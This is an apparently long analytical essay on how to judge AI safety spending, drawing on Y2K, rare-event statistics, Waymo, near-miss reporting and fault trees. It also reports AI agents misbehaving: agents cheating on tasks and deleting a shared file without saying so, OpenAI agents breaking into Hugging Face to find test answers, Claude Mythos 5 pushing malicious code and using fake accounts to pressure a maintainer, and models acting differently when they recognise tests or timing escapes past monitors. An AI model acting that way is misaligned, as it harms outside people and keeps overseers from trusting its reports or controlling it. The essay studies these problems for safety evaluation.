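Donors could spend the same money on slowing AI down. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities that make AI development safer: building new capabilities safely, judging how risky they are, and holding development back when necessary. Technical research mainly serves the first two. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that paying for prevention is no longer enough, and that capability progress must slow so that prevention can keep up.

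Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little, and that a society that stopped AI development would probably not keep it stopped for an extremely long time. People who expect AI to save many lives soon will think delay does more harm. But even if Grace is right that slowing down would be good, a donor still needs to know how much delay an additional dollar would produce.

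Suppose a donor believes that a year's delay by all the leading companies would lower the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent. If a $100 million campaign made such a delay half a percentage point more likely, it would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Spending the $100 million on research would be better if it removed more than a thousandth of the 10 percent risk. If the campaign made the delay only 0.05 percentage points more likely, research would have to remove only more than a ten-thousandth. Nobody has good evidence for how much the campaign or the research would achieve, so reasonable donors can choose differently.

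The choice also depends on what kind of delay is possible. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) compares two plans. The first is a global pause, ideally lasting decades, which needs public support, informed politicians and technology to check that everyone complies. In the second, the race continues, and the most careful companies would get ahead of their rivals, stop just before superintelligence and spend their lead of perhaps two or six months on alignment research, with help from very advanced AI. This plan needs strong safety teams inside the leading companies.

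Alexander thinks the global pause offers the best chance of survival but wants the second plan ready in case the pause fails. Alexander uses "SURA" for the view that careful companies should stop and raise awareness, whatever their rivals do, and objects that this would give up the second plan for little or no extra chance of a pause. The second plan's few months would be most useful if AI could do the hardest safety research, but the TASTE results suggest that AI is still poor at judging which of that research is worth doing.

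Research and delay also make each other more valuable, because extra time does little good if nobody uses it to make models safer, and research does more good if it has longer to produce results. Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged and revised their arguments privately before publishing *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, and each persuaded the other on many points.

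Alignment research and campaigning need different people. A campaign hires lobbyists, organisers and film-makers, few of whom could do alignment research. This difference matters more when deciding where to give the next dollar than when judging the field as a whole. If the best research groups can't hire any faster, a donor who believes that research has done more good on average may still give the next $100 million to a campaign. The donor may instead choose research if campaigners already have more money than they can use well, or if AI agents let research groups expand without hiring.

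## Measuring a disaster that did not happen

Donors who pay for AI safety research, or for a campaign to slow AI down, will probably never learn whether their money prevented a catastrophe. If no catastrophe comes, the work may have averted one, or there may have been nothing to avert, and donors would see the same outcome either way. Governments and companies faced the same problem on 1 January 2000, when no disaster followed after they had spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing for the Y2K bug.

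### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. In the late 1980s, a British supermarket's stock system reportedly rejected tinned meat that expired in 2000 because it calculated that it was nearly 90 years old. By 1998, many people feared that power grids, banks and aircraft would fail together at midnight on New Year's Eve 1999.

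*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending on repairs at about $100 billion and cites worldwide estimates of up to $500 billion. The failures that followed were minor. Some Medicare payments came late, a few credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked poorly for a time. The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, but Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of it had been wasted.

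A quiet New Year could not settle whether the bug had been dangerous. Suppose someone had thought the bug equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If repairs had a 95 percent chance of fixing a dangerous bug, a quiet night was almost as likely in both cases, so the probability that the bug had been dangerous falls only from 50 to 49 percent. A quiet night in a country that had repaired nothing would be much stronger evidence that the bug was harmless. If a dangerous bug left alone had only a 10 percent chance of causing no serious trouble, the probability falls from 50 to 9 percent.

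Quiggin therefore relies on the places that prepared least. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Nothing serious happened in either country, or in the many schools and small businesses that had done little. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems each had. Its index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, but the Center acknowledged that no significant differences in outcomes had yet appeared.

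Defenders of the spending reply that these places were not really unprepared. Repairing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but only a few cents by the end, so countries that started late could do the same work for far less. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software companies sent out corrections worldwide, which protected customers who had done nothing. If, with such help, a dangerous bug had a 70 percent chance of causing no serious trouble in Italy, the lack of serious trouble there lowers the probability that the bug was dangerous only from 50 to 41 percent.

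Quiggin finds this reply hard to reconcile with the official account, in which every organisation had to check huge numbers of devices one by one. If copying other countries' solutions was so cheap, Australia could have copied them too, instead of spending an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. This is a good argument that any single country could have spent less, but somebody had to develop the tools first.

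The best evidence comes from testing systems before repairing them, because this shows directly what would have happened without the repairs. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes several such tests. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants to 31 December 1999. The security system locked everyone in or out, and the machines that recorded working hours stopped. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers in its food factories and found that 83 used dates, about three of which would have gone wrong. So the danger was real, but only for a minority of systems. Forecasters had expected 2 to 3 percent of chips built into equipment to fail, but tests in late 1999 suggested that 0.001 percent would.

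Both sides can accept these results. Quiggin agrees that large organisations had to repair systems that depended on correct dates, and objects mainly to the rest of the effort, which included checking microwave ovens. For most systems, Quiggin would have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them. The spending may therefore have been worthwhile on average, even if the last billion dollars achieved almost nothing.

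The Senate committee and Quiggin also disagree about which point in time to judge the spending from. The committee defends it by what people knew in 1998 and early 1999, much as a homeowner can defend buying fire insurance in a year without a fire. Quiggin replies that the evidence had changed by mid-1999. Consultants had expected about a third of all failures to occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000, but no critical system had failed.

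Few of the people who judged the Y2K effort were neutral. Thomas had led a consulting firm's international work on the problem, and Quiggin had publicly called the fear exaggerated in 1999. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* reported in 2009 that no government, company or university had properly investigated whether the money was well spent. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

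### What a clean record can show

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that if none of *n* patients has had a complication, the highest plausible risk is about 3/*n*. After 300 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out a risk above 1 percent, but not a risk of 0.9 percent.

The rule follows from multiplying probabilities. If the risk in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, since any higher risk would produce no events less than 5 percent of the time. For small risks, the limit is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table uses the exact formula and treats each year as a trial.

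| Years without an event | Highest plausible yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

People have used language models widely for only about four years. Four years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above 53 percent, and hardly anyone thought the risk was that high. They do little to settle whether the yearly risk is 1 percent or 0.1 percent, because the chance of a clean record is 96 percent under the first estimate and 99.6 percent under the second.

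The record alone can give an upper limit but not a best estimate. For that, statisticians can combine the record with a prior, a description of what they believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting estimates. After four years without an event, one common neutral prior puts the chance of an event in the fifth year at 17 percent, and another puts it at 10 percent. The paper recommends openly using all available knowledge in the prior. For AI, the estimate will therefore depend mostly on arguments about how AI might cause a catastrophe.

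Showing that prevention has lowered a risk takes even more data, because it requires enough events both before and after. Suppose the accident rate halves between two equal periods, with 50 accidents expected in the first and 25 in the second. The difference between the two counts varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(50 + 25), or 8.7. Statisticians usually accept that the rate has changed only if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, or 17 accidents. The expected difference is 25, and the actual difference will exceed 17 about four times in five.

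An 80 percent chance of detecting a halved accident rate requires roughly 75 accidents, though other approximations give 68 to 74. With only 12 accidents, eight expected before the change and four after, the chance is about one in five. For a catastrophe that would otherwise strike once a century, collecting 75 would take 5,000 years before the rate halved and another 5,000 after. The reduction that would justify donors' giving in 2026, about 1 in 1.8 million, is far too small to detect from any such record.

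A record of outcomes cannot show that prevention has made a one-off catastrophe less likely. The record is no help at all for extinction, because people can consult it only if they have survived. Other fields deal with rare disasters by studying something that happens more often.

### Comparing protected places with unprotected ones

Disasters that are rare in one place can be common across a whole country. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, used this to estimate the return on US government spending to prepare for floods, hurricanes and other natural disasters. They compared damage in each county with what the government had spent on preparedness there over the two previous election cycles, controlling for the county's usual level of damage, its recent disasters and nationwide changes.

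A 1 percent rise in preparedness spending was associated with a 0.105 percent fall in damage. One percent of the spending was $6.7 million, while 0.105 percent of the average damage was $49.4 million, so each dollar saved about $7 within one election cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness spending is worth about $15 when savings in later years are included, with a statistical margin of error from about $3 to $27. They note that the $15 is an average, and that the next project would probably save less because officials may already have chosen the most urgent ones.

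The method works because there were over 9,000 observations, and because a flood wall in one county does little for a distant one. It is much weaker when protection spreads, as it did when companies in one country wrote software fixes that Italians could use. AI safety work also spreads. If one company publishes a way to detect deceptive models, its rivals can adopt it, and an escaped model would threaten the customers of careful and careless companies alike. Researchers cannot observe a world without safety research to compare with this one.

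Researchers can still use comparison groups to measure how well a safeguard prevents common harms. A company could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users and count how often its coding agents delete the wrong files in each half. That would show whether the safeguard reduces such accidents, but not whether it would stop a model that was trying to escape.

### Waymo's crashes per mile

The driverless taxi company Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because crashes are frequent and somebody records the miles. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes these rates, counted per million miles:

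| Vehicles in crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag going off | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,020. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so any doubt must be about whether the comparison is fair.

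Drivers don't report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones to the federal regulator. American officials estimate that police don't hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The correction is based on a national estimate, though, and reporting may differ in the cities where Waymo operates.

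Location matters more, because the human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A company that drove in Phoenix but used San Francisco as its benchmark could look more than three times safer than it is. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched Waymo's cars and human drivers by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo also gives more weight to the human record in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles, and can't adjust for the time of day.

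The human group also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so Waymo's cars might be safer than the average without being safer than a sober person in a new car. An insurance study found 92 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all drivers, and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers drive, which makes a fair comparison with sober drivers much harder.

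Even 271 million miles are too few to tell whether Waymo's death rate is below the national average. At that average, about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect only three or four deaths over that distance. Waymo would need to drive roughly 2 billion miles to have a good chance of showing that it had halved the rate.

The figures also combine many versions of Waymo's software. If a new version tripled the rate of injury crashes, there would probably be about two in its first million miles instead of none or one, which could easily be bad luck. Waymo therefore decides whether a new version is ready using tests and a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that the cars are safe enough for the road), and uses the crash record only afterwards, to check that decision.

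AI companies could calculate similar rates for frequent failures, such as harmful errors per million tasks, if they agreed on what counts as a task and a failure. Waymo's software problem would be worse for them, because a new AI model may have abilities that the old one lacked and customers will give it new jobs, while a car with new software still drives on the same streets. If the old model couldn't break into other companies' systems, its clean record is weak evidence about the safety of a new model that can.

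### Learning from near misses

Plane crashes are so rare that investigators also study near misses. In 1974 an airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same kind of landing instruction and narrowly missed the same hill, but only that airline's pilots heard about it. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation.

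Near misses provide far more data than accidents. Suppose an industry has one accident every ten years and 100 near misses for each accident. Detecting a halved accident rate from accidents alone would take about 1,000 years. Near misses would occur ten times a year, so five years of data before the change and five years after it would be enough.

This works only if near misses and accidents decline together, and Waymo's figures show how that can fail. Among human drivers, about 6 percent of injury crashes cause serious injury or death. At that rate, Waymo's 180 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were about three. Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes, so the human ratio doesn't apply to them. Here the error made Waymo look more dangerous than it was, but another new technology could have few minor accidents and a higher share of severe ones.

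The nuclear industry tries to calculate the ratio for each event. Analysts at the American regulator take a real failure, such as a broken pump, and estimate how likely it was that the remaining equipment would also fail and let the reactor core overheat. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The analysts estimated that this had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. Ten events with the same risk would add up to 0.06 expected accidents, so the regulator can measure the danger even if no core is ever damaged.

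Near-miss counts also depend on honest reporting. In surveys before 2000, more than 70 percent of American companies said they had already experienced date failures, though the public had heard of almost none. After the New Year, 32 countries reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, even though news services had found many incidents in some of those countries. Reports can therefore rise because an industry has become more dangerous or only because its staff have become more candid.

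AI already produces near misses, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But nobody knows whether one such event in ten or one in a million would end in a catastrophe, because nobody has seen one develop into a catastrophe. Unlike a pump, a capable model might also hide its own failure, so a fall in reported escapes could mean that models had become either safer or better at avoiding notice.

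### Multiplying failure rates

Aircraft designers have to show that some failures are too rare to observe. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure to demonstrate the American standard of one failure per billion flight-hours. Designers instead draw a fault tree, which sets out every combination of smaller failures that could cause the rare failure. They measure how often each part fails, then multiply the rates where all the parts must fail together and add them where any one failure is enough.

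Suppose an aircraft can fly on any one of three hydraulic systems, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables all three, such as an exploding engine that cuts every pipe, the aircraft loses them all about once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often.

The nuclear industry used the same method before it had much experience of serious accidents. The Reactor Safety Study, which the American regulator published in 1975, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly that long in total, and at least five cores have melted, three of them at Fukushima in 2011. This isn't an exact test, because some of these reactors differed from the American ones in the study. But at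 Fukushima, one tsunami flooded backup generators that were supposed to fail independently, which shows how multiplying their failure probabilities can go wrong.

Fault trees can exaggerate risk too. An engineer who has never seen a part fail may use the rule of three's upper limit as its failure rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the engineer intended. If neither of two parts has failed in 300 trials, each has an upper limit of 1 percent, and the limits multiply to 1 in 10,000. With a neutral prior, the chance that the true product is higher is under 1 percent, compared with the usual 5 percent for a single limit.

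Stratigery's *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened* describes a 2011 article by the process-safety specialist Raymond Freeman, who found 13 ways to assign a frequency to a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Analysts who give such an estimate should say which method they used and how much the result changes under the others.

An AI company could draw a fault tree for a model's escape. The model would have to attempt it, a monitoring system would have to miss the attempt, and the barriers around the model would have to fail. If each event had a 1 percent chance and the three were independent, the combined risk would be one in a million. But companies often use one AI model to monitor another, and two models trained in similar ways may share blind spots. Thomas quotes a 1999 warning about the same weakness in factory controllers. The International Y2K Cooperation Center said a backup of similar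 design would not help, because the date change would hit it "just like the primary system".

AI also breaks the assumption that safeguards fail independently, in a way that pumps and pipes don't. A model trying to escape may wait until the monitor is weak and the barriers are down, which makes the failures coincide. If the failures coincided in one attempt in ten, the risk would be about one in a thousand instead of one in a million. A fault tree can still help a company find a missing safeguard, but its final probability deserves little trust unless someone has tested the safeguards together against a model that is trying to defeat them.

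### Credit and blame

Politicians find it hard to claim credit for preventing disasters. Healy and Malhotra measured damage and also examined how voters in more than 3,000 American counties responded to disaster spending in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared changes in the vote for the president's party with the government's spending in the three years before each election. They controlled for each county's lasting characteristics, the national mood and the county's previous vote.

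Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, which comes after a disaster. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, although each dollar prevented about $15 of damage. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million a year it spent on preparedness.

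Healy and Malhotra also found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. Voters gave no credit for relief that served a whole community, such as clearing debris, even though anyone could see the result. So the main reason voters don't reward spending on a flood wall may be that they receive no money from it, rather than that they can't see the damage it prevented.

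Later research disputes the idea that voters don't value preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who argue that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. The two findings are compatible if voters favour preparedness when asked but seldom know which politician paid for it.

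The year 2000 problem gave officials the opposite incentive. Quiggin points out that a manager who argued against expensive repairs would gain little if all went well and could lose their job if a system failed. A manager who repaired everything was safe, because a quiet New Year would look like proof that the repairs had worked. Everyone knew when failures would appear, and the same managers would still be there to take the blame. By contrast, a flood may come years after the politician who cut the budget for flood walls has left office.

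When it is hard to see what prevention achieved, people can therefore do too little of it or too much, depending on who will be blamed and when. A catastrophe from AI has no known date, which gives elected officials a reason to leave prevention to their successors. An AI company that expects lawsuits after an accident is more like the managers of 1999. It has good reason to pay for precautions it can point to afterwards, such as a long list of completed tests, even if less visible work would lower the risk more.

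## What can be measured in AI models and companies today

Nobody can observe the chance of an AI catastrophe, so people judge prevention by observable proxies. Safety test scores are quick to produce and easy to repeat, but relating them to real harm requires several assumptions. Incident counts are much closer to harm, but they depend on how hard people look for incidents. Experiments on single safeguards, trials with human volunteers and records of what companies do fall between the two.

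### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score a model. Companies report these scores assuming that a model with a better score will do less harm. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether many of the scores simply measured general ability. If so, a company could train a larger model and advertise the resulting rise in its safety score as progress in safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

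Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical exam questions. After putting the tests on a common scale, they found the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This sum captured about 71 percent of the variation between models and gave each model a single capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Without ties, the formula (Spearman's rank correlation) is:

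*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

*n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, *ρ* is 1 − 24/120, or 80 percent. Identical rankings give 100 percent and reversed rankings give −100 percent.

| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
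|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | An AI judge rates its conversation highly | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in story games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

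The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so a safety test that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to distinguish from another test of general ability. More capable models knew more about ethics, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

A small change of formula can determine how closely a calibration test tracks accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also improves when a model is right more often. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent, compared with 20 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

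Developers have reported results from capability tests as measures of safety. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions that can reveal prejudice and clear ones that check ordinary question answering. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported scores on the clear questions as a safety measure, although those scores correlated with capability at 77 percent.

The correlations could exist without capability causing good safety scores, because large companies train the most capable models and probably also do the most safety training. The sample is also small, at twenty-six models. For a popular test of which answers people prefer, the measured correlation of 62 percent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 31 to 81 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because several of the models came from the same families.

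A high correlation is also compatible with a fall in danger, since a more capable model may cause fewer accidents. But if the model's score would have risen without any safety research, the rise is no evidence that the research worked. A low correlation only rules out greater capability as the explanation for the rise, and the test may still measure nothing that matters.

Ren and colleagues advised designers of new safety tests to publish their tests' correlation with capability. They also suspected that tests of what a model tends to do are less prone to safetywashing than tests of what it knows, but warned against assuming so without checking. Tendencies matter more now that models work as agents, and some of the most quoted safety figures of late 2026 measure them.

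### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, the security start-up behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published figures on how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

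OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that companies can't train on them.

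*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the assumption that links these rates to risk, and that assumption has some support. InternetUA cites research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. At least one serious incident also began as cheating, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

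However, an average over 25 scenarios can hide how a model's cheating is distributed, which matters most. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4 percent, the same as a model that cheats 4 percent of the time in every scenario. A company that knew about the first model's weak spot could avoid it, but the second model could cheat anywhere. Small differences between scores also mean little. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1 percent and Astra scored 0.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

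The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the consequences of cheating could get worse even if models cheat no more often, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

Estimates of cheating also depend on the detector. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) lists earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark. One found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs, and another found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Kouremetis audited 1,518 runs by 22 models and found cheating in 37.1 percent of the successful runs under ordinary instructions. The audits covered different models and used different denominators, but a gap that large suggests some of them missed many cases of cheating. AISI, which uses an AI model to look for cheating, calls its own rates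 lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, says its figures describe what its current tool detected, not how any model actually behaves.

Cheating also distorts measures of dangerous ability. In Kouremetis's study, the models passed 41.5 percent of the hacking tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. A company that relied on the higher figure would overestimate its model's skill at the intended task and might miss that the model was probing the test equipment.

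### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural test is useful only if a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. An incident at AISI in July 2026 gave researchers reason to doubt this. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, leaving internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 runs an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to its model Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. In the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, although AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

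Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

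A model that believes it is being tested can behave worse, because it concludes that nobody will get hurt, but it can also behave better. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how Anthropic's researchers were unsure whether an earlier model was well behaved or only acted that way when it suspected it was being tested, because it was good at spotting tests.

If a model gets better at recognising tests, its measured rate of cheating can fall even though it cheats just as often in real use. Suppose a model cheats in 1 percent of the runs it recognises as tests and in 20 percent of all other runs. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, its measured rate is 4.8 percent. If the next version recognises 95 percent and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls by more than half, to about 2 percent, while the rate in real use stays at 20 percent.

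According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in this kind of test because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a model that suspects a simulation for invalid reasons could make the same mistake in a real situation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. AISI found no sabotage when it tested whether three Anthropic models would undermine safety research, but acknowledged that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

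Monitoring real use avoids part of the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before its staff used it more widely, but saw the most worrying behaviour only later, while monitoring that use. However, monitoring finds a problem only once the model is in a position to cause it.

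### What one safeguard changes

Even an accurate score can't show what prevention achieved unless researchers know what the score would have been without it. The Chinese company Moonshot published a rare comparison of this kind in October 2026, when it was about to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone could download. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company had first reduced the model's offensive skills.

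Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test that followed. An agent received a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to use the flaw to run code of its choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for the older model and a competitor.

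| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The safeguard lowered the score by 9.5 points. Over the same period, the score of Moonshot's best open model rose by 47.7 points because the rest of the training made it far more capable. Without the safeguard, the score would have risen by 57.2 points, so it prevented about a sixth of the increase. The safeguard worked but the danger still grew, and seeing both requires comparing the new model with the old one as well as comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro.

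The effect on attackers may be smaller than 9.5 points, since they can choose among models. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's model already solved 85.7 percent of the tasks. Releasing the uncut version would have raised the best score available from these two open models by 4.8 points, while releasing the trimmed version left it unchanged. For an attacker who would have used the better of the two anyway, the safeguard lowered the best available score by at most 4.8 points.

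Moonshot ran the test itself and chose the tasks, so outsiders could not check the comparison, though they can test the released model. Someone who downloads the weights could also train the model on hacking material again. The cost of that training would be a useful measure of how durable the protection is. The hacking score also doesn't show how much ordinary ability the model lost because of the cuts. The released model scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, but measuring the loss would require the uncut version's score on the same test.

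Companies also rely on safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to trick a model into helping with biological weapons succeeded 2.9 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them would have a 77 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 96 percent chance against Neon. Halving the success rate of a single attempt therefore does much less to stop a persistent attacker than one who tries once, unless the company also notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

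### A trial with human volunteers

A model that answers biology questions well might still be little help with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly gave about half of them the leading AI models of mid-2025 plus the internet, and the other half the internet alone. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants tried, without being shown how, to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

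Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models had outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, so the trial showed a large gap between test scores and practical help. Participants with AI struggled most with molecular cloning, where the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

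Too few people finished for the trial to rule out that AI helps. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or raising it by a factor of 2.6. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, the trial would have needed about 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had. Partial progress gave more information. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of those without it. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

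The study's design is a better guide for future work than its result, because the models tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues chose the main outcome in advance, randomised the groups and had assessors judge success without knowing who had used AI. They also measured what people managed to do instead of what they knew. Inferring risk from the study still requires assuming that novices in a supervised laboratory resemble attackers, who may have more training, more time or a stronger motive.

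The same design could measure how well a safeguard works. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety filters switched off, so their trial measured how much an unprotected model helps. A third group could use the same models with the filters on. If 30 percent of people completed a task with unfiltered models, 20 percent with filtered ones and 18 percent with the internet alone, the filters would have removed 10 of the 12 percentage points of extra help. Without the internet-only group, nobody could tell whether the remaining 20 percent succeeded because the filters failed or because they didn't need the model's help.

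### Thresholds, safety cases and outside review

Company conduct is a less direct measure of risk than a trial, but it covers how companies respond to worrying test results. For example, companies make if-then commitments to act when a model reaches a danger threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

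OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rated a model Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. By the company's definition, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating is evidence of greater danger, but prevention here consists of what OpenAI did next, so the rating should not count as a failure of prevention. A more useful measure is whether the safeguards were in place before the model reached the level that required them.

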